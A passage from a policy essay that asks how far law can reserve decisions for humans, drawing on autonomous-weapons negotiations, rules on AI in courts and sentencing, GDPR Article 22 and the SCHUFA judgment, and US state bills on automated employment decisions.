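The other explanation is that some governments oppose new restrictions because they want to develop the weapons. The Russian delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons have "big advantages" for limiting harm. Advocacy groups accuse Russia in particular of obstruction, and Africanews reports that both Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the weapons. No government gives this as its reason, so the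 explanation is an inference from what governments build and how they vote.

The claim that existing law suffices could still be sincere. Attackers already have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC answers that users who can't predict what a weapon will do may be unable to meet those duties, so the law needs rules about the weapon as well as the attack.

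There is another reason to suspect that opponents of a protocol on autonomous weapons acted from interest. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026 only 111 of the 128 parties had joined the one on blinding lasers. The opponents could therefore have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Refusing did not weaken their own legal position, but it prevented a treaty among other countries. That makes sense if they expect a treaty to put pressure even on states outside it, by making the weapons look illegitimate. India, which did not vote against the October resolution, said openly that states should avoid stigmatising new technology.

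Singapore and South Korea hesitated for another reason. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons were not party to it, and South Korea wanted to keep all the major states in the process. Russia has also insisted on the CCW, where it can block a decision by itself, and its Foreign Ministry calls that forum the "only optimal one".

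### A ban on weapons with no human control

The two explanations predict different responses to a very narrow rule. If opponents object mainly to vague boundaries, they should accept a ban on weapons with no human control at all, since that is the clearest case. If they want freedom to act as they choose, they should reject that ban too.

On the public record Russia refused, because its delegate rejected any additional restrictions or prohibitions, however narrow. The United States argued that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, which also suggests refusal but leaves room for a political promise. Israel's position is harder to read. At the preparatory meeting its delegate praised the September report, stressed that it did not prejudge the legal status of any rules, and offered to continue talking, but in October Israel voted against negotiations as such.

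The history of the drafts is the closest thing to a direct test. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft still prohibited systems without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Thirteen months later, delegates had replaced the ban with a statement that such control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take. In an earlier round, Russia and the United States objected to mentioning human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

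This test is imperfect because "context-appropriate" is a matter of degree, and a state could have objected to the ban for that reason. The October resolution didn't isolate the question either, because a vote for it was a vote for negotiating a whole set of rules.

A ban on weapons with no human control at all could also cover almost nothing. Somebody always launches the weapon and tells it what to look for, so a government could say that every weapon in its arsenal is under some human control. To make the ban cover more, negotiators would have to say how much control is enough, which brings back the boundary problem. A narrow nuclear pledge at least reserves for humans the act that matters most, the order to fire. A pledge that humans will switch on autonomous weapons would reserve far less. This is the best case for the discreteness argument in these talks, because it explains why negotiators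 could not copy the wording of the nuclear pledge.

Vagueness doesn't explain why the opponents also resisted fairly clear lines, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Japan is another example, although it was not among the five states that voted no in October. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the Japanese government said that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement, but it asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. Japan's objection to a treaty can't have been that this line was too vague, since the government had drawn it for its own forces. Its stated concern was that rules would be ineffective unless every state concerned, including those with the most advanced technology, took part.

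## Court rulings, risk scores and drafting software

A criminal sentence resembles an order to use nuclear weapons more closely than an air strike does. One judge pronounces it on a known date and signs a record that a higher court can review. If discreteness makes a decision easier to reserve for humans, lawmakers should have found it easy to promise that humans will keep sentencing people, and they have. But software can enter nearly every step of the long process that leads to a sentence.

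### One burglary case from arrest to sentence

Suppose police in an American city arrest a man for breaking into a shop. Software may have helped them find him. RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) covers tools ranging from investigative analysis to supervision. According to Brookings' *States can and should regulate AI in criminal justice*, most of the AI tools that American criminal justice agencies are adopting have not been independently validated.

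A program may also draft the police report. Since January 2026, California has required police agencies to have a policy that such reports name the program and carry the officer's signature, according to California Courts (2025). A judge can throw out evidence or a weak charge. But if the draft omits a fact, such as that a shop's back door was already open, the judge will hear about it only if the defence finds out.

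Next, a judge decides whether to release the man until trial. Many American courts use a risk score here, and a common one, the Public Safety Assessment, works by simple addition. To estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, it adds:

- one point for a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- one point for any earlier conviction
- two points for one missed court date in the past two years, or four for more than one
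- one point for an older missed date

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a scale from 1 to 6. If the man has one old conviction and missed one hearing last year, he has three points, which convert to a 4. Without the missed hearing he would score a 2. The score doesn't reflect why he missed it. A judge who learns that he was in hospital that day can ignore the 4 and release him, but bail hearings often last only a few minutes, so somebody has to mention the hospital stay quickly.

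The bail decision affects the rest of the case. Using cases from Philadelphia and Miami, the economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that releasing defendants before trial made them less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty. A defendant who pleads guilty to go home gives up a trial, where someone might have corrected errors in the police report. The judge can reject the plea, but usually sees little of the evidence.

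If the man does go to trial, the judge has to settle questions of law, such as whether the police searched his flat legally. A program can look for precedents, summarise hours of recorded interviews or put events in order. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge can check a program's work by opening the cases and playing the recordings. This will reveal a precedent that doesn't exist, but not a real one that the program missed.

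Judges are better placed to catch mistakes than a commander with a shortlist of targets, because the prosecution and the defence do their own research and each has a reason to point out the other's errors, while nobody argues for the person targeted before an air strike.

After a conviction, a probation officer writes a report for the judge, often with a score for the risk that the defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of these scores in *State v. Loomis* in 2016, as long as they did not determine the sentence. The judge can question the officer, order another report and impose any sentence the law allows.

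If a judge has settled on a three-year sentence and asks a program to write up the reasons, the program affects little more than the wording. But a draft requested before the judge has decided will already contain a result, and arguing against a finished draft takes effort. Even a judge who decides first may miss a mistake by handing over the writing, because judges sometimes discover while writing out their reasons that a conclusion they felt sure of doesn't hold up.

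Unlike a pilot over a target, a judge can go back to any of these steps before pronouncing the sentence. After that, a judge in an American federal court has 14 days to correct a clear error and, with few exceptions, must then leave any changes to an appeal court.

The judge's final act in a criminal case could matter a great deal, but how much it does depends on how often judges go back and check the work behind it. A judge with forty bail hearings in a morning can't check much. MacKenzie (2026), a retired judge, warns that AI may encourage courts "to defer too readily to algorithmic conclusions".

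### The French rule of 1978

A legislature that wants to prevent such deference can require a human to make the ruling, or it can restrict what the ruling is based on. France did the latter in Article 2 of its data protection law of January 1978. A court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could not be based on "automated processing of information giving a definition of the profile or personality" of the person concerned. Decisions by public authorities and private bodies could not be based *solely* on such processing, so an official, unlike a judge, could weigh a computer profile along with other factors.

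Parliament has since reworded the rule but kept the difference. Under the current Article 47, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data "intended to evaluate certain aspects of the personality" of that person. Article 95 repeats this for criminal justice. That provision goes back to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which a committee adopted in April 2018. The amendment barred other decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only from being based on automated processing alone.

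A French judge probably could not cite the American bail score as a ground for detaining someone. The judge could use software for research, summaries and drafting, because a program that condenses witness statements doesn't evaluate anyone's personality. A summary that described the defendant as impulsive would be a harder case.

The rule doesn't fit the discreteness argument well, because Parliament limited a step that comes before the ruling without first defining the whole process of judging, and the limit has lasted almost fifty years. But French courts in 1978 had little use for such profiles, so nobody had much to lose. A judge who looked at a profile and then gave other reasons would also break the rule without leaving a trace, so the rule's survival is weak evidence that judges have followed it.

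### Courts in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers earlier stages of a court's work, but it regulates the software instead of banning it. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a set of facts. Providers of such systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

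Recital 61 reserves the ruling itself for humans. It states that AI can support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty on its own. So the binding articles cover the software used before the ruling, while only a recital covers the ruling itself, which other lawmakers find easiest to reserve.

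Article 6(3) exempts some of the upstream software. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task. The provider assesses whether its system qualifies and must document the assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify, so a reoffending score can't be exempted.

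Software that summarizes the evidence is harder to classify. It helps a court research the facts, a use that Annex III treats as high-risk, but summarizing is also plainly preparatory. Whether the summary materially influences the outcome depends on whether the judge reads the evidence too, and the provider can't know that when classifying the program.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start for Annex III uses in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since February 2025, a narrower rule has banned using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The scope of this ban, like that of the French rule for officials, depends on the word "solely".

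### The Chinese opinion of 2022

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology develops. AI output can serve only as a reference, and judges bear responsibility for the ruling. They may also decline to use an AI tool or stop using it at any time.

In the same opinion, the court encouraged the use of AI at nearly every step before the ruling, including reviewing evidence, finding statutes and similar cases, and drafting and checking legal documents. It also supported software that warns when a ruling departs from the usual outcome. A judge can ignore the warning, but a judge who expects one may move towards the typical sentence beforehand. The opinion therefore protects the judge's authority to decide but does little to keep the judgment independent of the software.

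### How Virginia's bill narrowed

Virginia enacted its own law reserving decisions for humans in 2025. The sponsor's first draft covered steps leading up to a decision, but the version the legislature passed covers the final decision.

- On 13 January, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) would have required a qualified person to review and approve every AI recommendation before anyone used it even to inform a decision on release, sentencing, probation or parole. That person would have had to record the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.
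- On 17 January, a House committee of the Virginia General Assembly dropped the review and the records. AI output could inform a decision but not be its sole basis, and a human had to make the final decision.
- On 12 February, a Senate committee of the Virginia General Assembly wrote that the judicial officer or other person in charge must make the decision, and not "solely" on an AI recommendation.
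- On 2 April, the bill became law with a change from the governor, Glenn Youngkin. The "solely" test had gone, and in its place the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025) forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The House accepted the governor's version by 96 votes to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025).

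The changes matter for the man who scored 4. The definition in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) includes any algorithm that analyses data and generates predictions, so it covers the bail score even though the score is calculated by simple addition. The January bill would have required someone to write down why they accepted the 4. Under the Senate's wording, a judge who considered only the 4 would have broken the law, though this would have been hard to prove. Under the law as it stands, that judge complies, because a human was involved and made the decision. The defence can still challenge the score, but only in ways the law already permitted.

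The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said he wanted to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The final text doesn't limit reliance. As the discreteness argument would predict, lawmakers kept cutting until they reached something everyone could identify, the presence of a person. But the January bill would also have created paperwork for every score, and legislators may have cut it to save courts time. It isn't clear from the drafts which reason mattered more.

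### Judges and arbitrators in California

In California the cuts seem to have had less to do with unclear boundaries. As it stood in June 2026, Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. This upstream rule had a fairly clear test, since the answer is yes or no. Within weeks an Assembly committee removed it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. Legislators instead told the Judicial Council, which writes the courts' rules, to revisit its existing standard on AI. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026) notes that they did not prescribe content or set a deadline.

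*AI's impact in California courts* (Adams and Klein, 2026) describes a dispute between the judiciary and the legislature over who should govern judges' use of AI. If the duty was removed to protect judicial independence, a more precise definition would not have prevented its removal.

The same law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is much stricter on arbitrators, the private decision-makers parties can choose instead of a court. From January 2027, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. That wording is very broad, but earlier drafts also barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision. An Assembly committee deleted that clause in August.

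It is unclear what the remaining words cover. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The program produces an outcome, which a human arbitrator reviews and authorises. ComplexDiscovery points out that the text leaves open whether that human has delegated "any part" of the decision. Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* reports that the bill's author, Senator Tom Umberg, described its effect more narrowly, as a requirement that a human "make ultimate decisions with respect to arbitration". The rule that lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI is similarly unclear. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) observes that legislators defined neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law".

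### What the laws cover

| Rule | Who must decide | Limits on upstream steps |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Not stated | No personality profile as a basis for rulings on behaviour |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A human, in a recital | Duties on research and interpretation software, with an exemption for preparatory tasks |
| China, 2022 | The judge | AI output only as a reference |
| Virginia, 2025 | The judicial officer or other person in charge | None |
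| California, 2026 | The arbitrator | No delegation of "any part" of deciding, and disclosure of AI material from outside the record |

Lawmakers in very different political systems have accepted that humans should give rulings, and in Virginia no voting member of the House opposed the final text. The lack of a clear boundary around judging has therefore not stalled the adoption of these commitments, but it has affected what they cover. Virginia's legislators dropped their limits on software used before the ruling, the Chinese court set almost none, and the EU's limits depend on a provider's guess about how a judge will use a program.

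Adoption was easy partly because none of these lawmakers needed a rival's agreement. A court loses only some speed by keeping its judges, whereas an army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a battle. Almost nobody opposed them, either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) quotes even Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association and promotes its AI arbitrator, as saying that "Courts will always and should always have humans in the loop".

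The French rule also shows that a limit naming one kind of software and one kind of ruling can be fairly clear, even if it doesn't cover the final act. Legislators have more trouble writing a clear limit when it covers a whole activity, such as deciding or practising law.

### How judges use the tools

The best evidence on judges' use of AI is an American survey. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

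Most of the federal judges surveyed had used AI in their work. Thirty per cent used it for legal research and 15.5 per cent for reviewing documents, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. Only 1.8 per cent used it to draft rulings or other documents that courts file. The same share said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5 per cent to "inform decisions", according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

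Many judges research the law with AI, but few say that AI informs their decisions, which is odd because judges read precedents in order to decide. Some respondents may have taken "inform" to mean direct advice on the outcome. If so, they too defined the decision narrowly, treating research as preparation for it. Providers who want the exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act would have to make much the same argument.

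These figures are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, 1.8 per cent is about two people, and a judge who let a program decide cases would be unlikely to admit it. About half of the respondents said that they did not use AI in their work, which is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent unless some of them didn't count the AI features in legal databases. Judges reported slightly more use among their staff, which matters because clerks write many first drafts. One in three judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20 per cent prohibited it and 17.6 per cent discouraged it, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*.

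State courts seem to be more cautious. In a survey of 443 state, county and municipal judges and court staff, 17 per cent said their court used generative AI and 70 per cent said it prohibited AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*. That may be changing, as the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges made by the company Learned Hand, and the California committee's analysis counts pilots in at least nine other states.

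Two incidents show how errors in AI-assisted work can get into a ruling even when a judge has to issue it. In July 2025 the federal judges Julien Neals, in New Jersey, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research in Neals's case and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help with a draft in Wingate's. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual checks. Each ruling had a named judge, a date and a public record, but still contained mistakes that a careful reading would have caught. The public record helped afterwards, because the lawyers in the cases could read the rulings and complain.

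A judge who delegates a decision but makes no obvious mistakes is harder to catch. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had let AI decide his case without any human deliberation. In August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed his suit because judges are immune from suits over their rulings, without deciding whether the state judge had used AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh wrote that if the claim were true, the remedy would be an appeal or judicial discipline.

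Arbitrators' awards have no such protection. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). An appeal court could overturn a judge's ruling for the same reason, but the losing party would first need some evidence of how the judge reached it. The disclosure duty that California's legislators removed would have provided part of that evidence.

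## How data protection law decides which step is the decision

According to *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), EU lawmakers drew on the 1978 French law when they wrote Article 15 of their 1995 data protection directive. The French law banned decisions based solely on a computer profile. In 2016, EU lawmakers included an updated version of Article 15 as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

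Lenders, employers and welfare offices use software to score millions of people, and usually a person signs off on the result. Lawyers have therefore had to argue case by case about which step counts as the decision, in more detail than diplomats in Geneva or legislators writing rules for judges.

### The conditions and the exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out three conditions in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A case must meet all of them:

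- There is a decision.
- It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.
- It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

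A company or public body may still automate the decision in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in, so the human gets involved after the decision, and only on request.

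Scholars used to disagree about whether the right in Article 22 applied only when someone invoked it. The Court settled this in 2023 by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains. That makes it a commitment to keep decisions in human hands, though one with large exceptions.

The word "solely" would make the rule easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough, because a company could pay someone to approve every result. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities therefore count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Future of Privacy Forum (2022) surveyed the case law and concluded that a "solely automated" process can sometimes include human involvement. In April 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed Uber's deactivation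 of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was largely symbolic.

Such rulings deal with people who add almost nothing to a decision. Most software supplements the judgment of people who do contribute, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a reissue of a 2019 article, notes that these systems appear to escape the prohibition in Article 22. It calls the 1995 version a "dead letter" and expects Article 22 to have little more effect.

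### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified five complications for Article 22 that arise when people and programs make decisions in several stages.

First, human attention may be adequate overall but missing for some people. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A recruiting tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts the red rejections as solely automated. An auditor who asked whether a human reviews applications would get an accurate "yes", even though the red candidates got only a glance.

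The second complication is which step counts as the decision. Suppose a landlord buys a score from a tenant-checking company and turns down everyone who scores below 60. The decision might be the company's calculation, the landlord's choice of 60 as the cut-off, or the letter of refusal, in which case a human made it.

Third, it is unclear whether "significant" refers to what a process could do to someone or only to what it did. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, a program approves applicants if it finds nothing against them and passes the rest to an official. The check could have led to a refusal for any applicant, but everyone the program handles alone is approved. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) concludes that Article 22 covers approvals too. She relies on Binns and Veale's comparison of Article 22 with the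 EU's parallel rule for police forces, which mentions "adverse" effects while Article 22 doesn't.

The fourth complication is that an upstream program can rule out an outcome before any human looks. If a program forwards 20 of 1,000 job applicants to a recruiter, the recruiter can review all 20 carefully and still can't hire any of the other 980.

Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from earlier steps that also matter. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and officials looked harder at those rated higher risk. The Home Office argued that it used the tool "only" to allocate applications, "not to decide them". An official decided every case and could have approved any of them, which distinguishes this from the recruiter's 20. But an applicant whose papers got more scrutiny was probably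 more likely to be refused over a small discrepancy. Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) had already pointed out that an automated first stage can determine which human assesses a case, and the type and quality of that person's input.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considered the fifth complication perhaps the most significant. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases.

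### The argument over the word "decision"

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The legal scholar Lee Bygrave described making one as adopting a particular attitude or stance towards a person, as distinct from the stages that prepare or support it. On that description, a credit score might be a decision, since "this person probably won't repay" could be a stance, or it might only be preparation for the lender's stance.

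A few months before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (2023) that "decision" should be read broadly enough to include recommendations. One of their reasons was that, under the recitals, a decision "may include a measure". Another was that it would be absurd to let companies automate as they liked as long as a human was somewhere in the process, even if that person's involvement made no difference. Their test case was a hypothetical search tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit.

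They also acknowledged the objection that if a recommendation is already a decision, a human following, questioning or ignoring it makes no difference to whether Article 22 applies. The word "solely" then seems redundant, although judges usually assume that legislators intended every word to have an effect.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because on the broad reading the human's contribution would still matter, under the third condition instead of the second. A recommendation that officials often reject would be a decision based solely on automated processing, but it might not affect anyone significantly. The CJEU resolved the matter in roughly this way.

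### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to repay debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

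OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered yes. It took the three conditions in turn:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
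2. The scoring is profiling, so it meets the condition of automated processing. The Court did not consider the lender's staff at this point.
3. The score significantly affects the person, because according to the Wiesbaden court a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court supported this by pointing out that the opposite answer could leave applicants turned down by an automated process that nobody had to account for. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score. The lender might have to, but generally couldn't because it doesn't have the information. The Court also saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

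The Court in effect measured the weight of an upstream step, which is the most important of the five indicators of discreteness, and treated that step as the decision because of its weight. The score counted as a decision even though the lender's refusal still had a named person and a date.

The score is also easy to pick out because one company produces it, at a definite time, as a number on record. Davis and Schwemer's search tool would be harder to pick out, because a list of similar cases can steer an official without pointing to any result. So the judgment shows that a court can identify a step other than the final act, but not that it could do so for every kind of influence.

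### Cases after SCHUFA

Although the score counted as a decision, it could still be legal if an exception applied. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scores. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its production. The German government proposed new rules on scoring in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early.

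Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment two weeks after it came out. The public employment service wanted to use a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, and the group would affect the help they got. Advisers could change a jobseeker's group. The court overturned a ruling in the employment service's favour because the lower court had not established how far the advisers' choices would depend on the program's estimate.

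In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on SyRI, a government system that searched combined records for signs of welfare fraud and produced risk reports on individuals. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that a report had a significant effect on the person, but gave no opinion on whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR. The court used the effect as one reason for finding that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. After SCHUFA, a court with the same facts would probably have to ask how strongly the investigators relied on the reports.

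In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn about a score. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her as a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, and that a formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interest against the customer's. OQ had faced the same claim of secrecy seven years earlier.

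### The British test of meaningful involvement

A legislature can also respond by rewriting the test. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

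Parliament also reversed the default, so companies may now automate significant decisions, including most consumer credit decisions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and have a human intervene if asked. In the regulator's recruiting example, the red candidates' rejections would presumably still count as solely automated, but they would now require those safeguards instead of being banned.

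Ministers could make the British test much clearer, for example by requiring that a reviewer see the underlying documents as well as the score. But the test concerns how much a human contributes to "the decision" and doesn't specify which step that is. A British court could still follow the CJEU in treating a credit agency's score as a decision in itself, though it doesn't have to.

*Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the new rules are ambiguous and encourage token human involvement. The incentive exists because a company that can show meaningful involvement avoids the safeguards. It is probably weaker than under the old rule, because a company that admits to full automation now faces some duties to its customers instead of a prohibition.

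### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed a smaller change on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten the right in Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, also read it as abandoning a general ban.

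The rewording alone would have changed little, because the three permitted cases were the same as the existing exceptions, and a rule that allows something only in three cases prohibits it in all others. The bigger change was to the contract exception, which would have let a company claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. This matters because a human could probably assess any loan or job application.

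None of this addressed which step is the decision. A credit agency whose score counts as a decision usually has no contract with the person it scores, so the looser exception would have helped lenders more than agencies.

Governments discussed a compromise text on the proposal's GDPR chapter in February 2026, according to a timeline on Mondaq. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped. In April the European Parliament was still working on the parts about personal data, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

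The part of the package that amends the AI Act moved much faster, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the two parts had "diverged sharply". The data part still needed negotiations between the Council and Parliament and then formal votes, so Article 22 was probably unchanged in late 2026.

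### What it costs to move the decision upstream

The CJEU's approach weakens the third premise of the discreteness argument, that a process of many steps gives the parties no shared line. SCHUFA and its critics placed the decision at different steps, and the court chose one although they had not agreed on a boundary beforehand. A commitment to keep a decision in human hands can therefore survive a process of many steps where a court has authority over everyone involved. States negotiating over weapons in Geneva have no such court, so the judgment is only weak evidence about those talks.

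The approach makes the law less predictable. Suppose Bank A refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while Bank B also reads their payslips and refuses 55. The agency calculates scores the same way for both banks and may not know how either uses them, but it has probably made a decision about Bank A's applicants and perhaps not about Bank B's. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. That is hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases".

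Even the 97 refusals don't establish whether the score determined the outcome. People with low scores often have low incomes too, and Bank A might have turned down most of them even without the score. To find out, an investigator would need to use the bank's records to compare applicants with similar incomes but different scores.

Palmiotto considers SCHUFA clear-cut because there was evidence that the bank had no real discretion, but expects the Court's idea of a "determining role" to be harder to apply outside lending. An asylum official, for instance, may combine a program's assessment of a document with an interview and reports on the applicant's country. The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl found "significant inconsistencies and contradictions" among national authorities and courts over when a decision counts as based solely on automated processing.

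*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company could meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, a bank might train its staff to question a score and find that they go along with it anyway.

Enforcement is harder still. The same paper calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. People who suspect that no human did often don't know that a program was involved. The British visa tool ran for about five years before campaigners challenged it in 2020. The Home Office withdrew it before a court could rule, so the details of how it worked remain unknown.

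The right to information only partly helps applicants show that a decision falls under Article 22. Companies have to explain the logic of a decision if it does, but an applicant may need that explanation to show that it does. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, the UK Parliament's new law likewise limits the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment helps by letting people ask the agency how it calculated the score. But the agency's explanation doesn't show whether the lender drew strongly on that score, and an applicant can't tell from one refusal whether other people with the same score were refused too.

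## Dismissals, insurance denials and prescriptions in US state law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so state legislators have mostly regulated one kind of decision at a time. Dismissals, refusals to pay for treatment and prescriptions each end in a single documented act, and a state can regulate them without a rival's consent. If the discreteness argument holds outside war and the courts, these decisions should be easy for lawmakers to reserve for humans.

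### California's first bill on dismissals

In September 2025 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and the state's federation of labor unions sponsored it. It applied to automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment.

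The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* describes two sets of rules of very different breadth. The first covered three decisions. An employer could not rely solely on software to discipline, dismiss or "deactivate" a worker (shut a contractor, such as a driver, out of an app). If the employer relied primarily on the software, a human had to review its output and any other relevant information.

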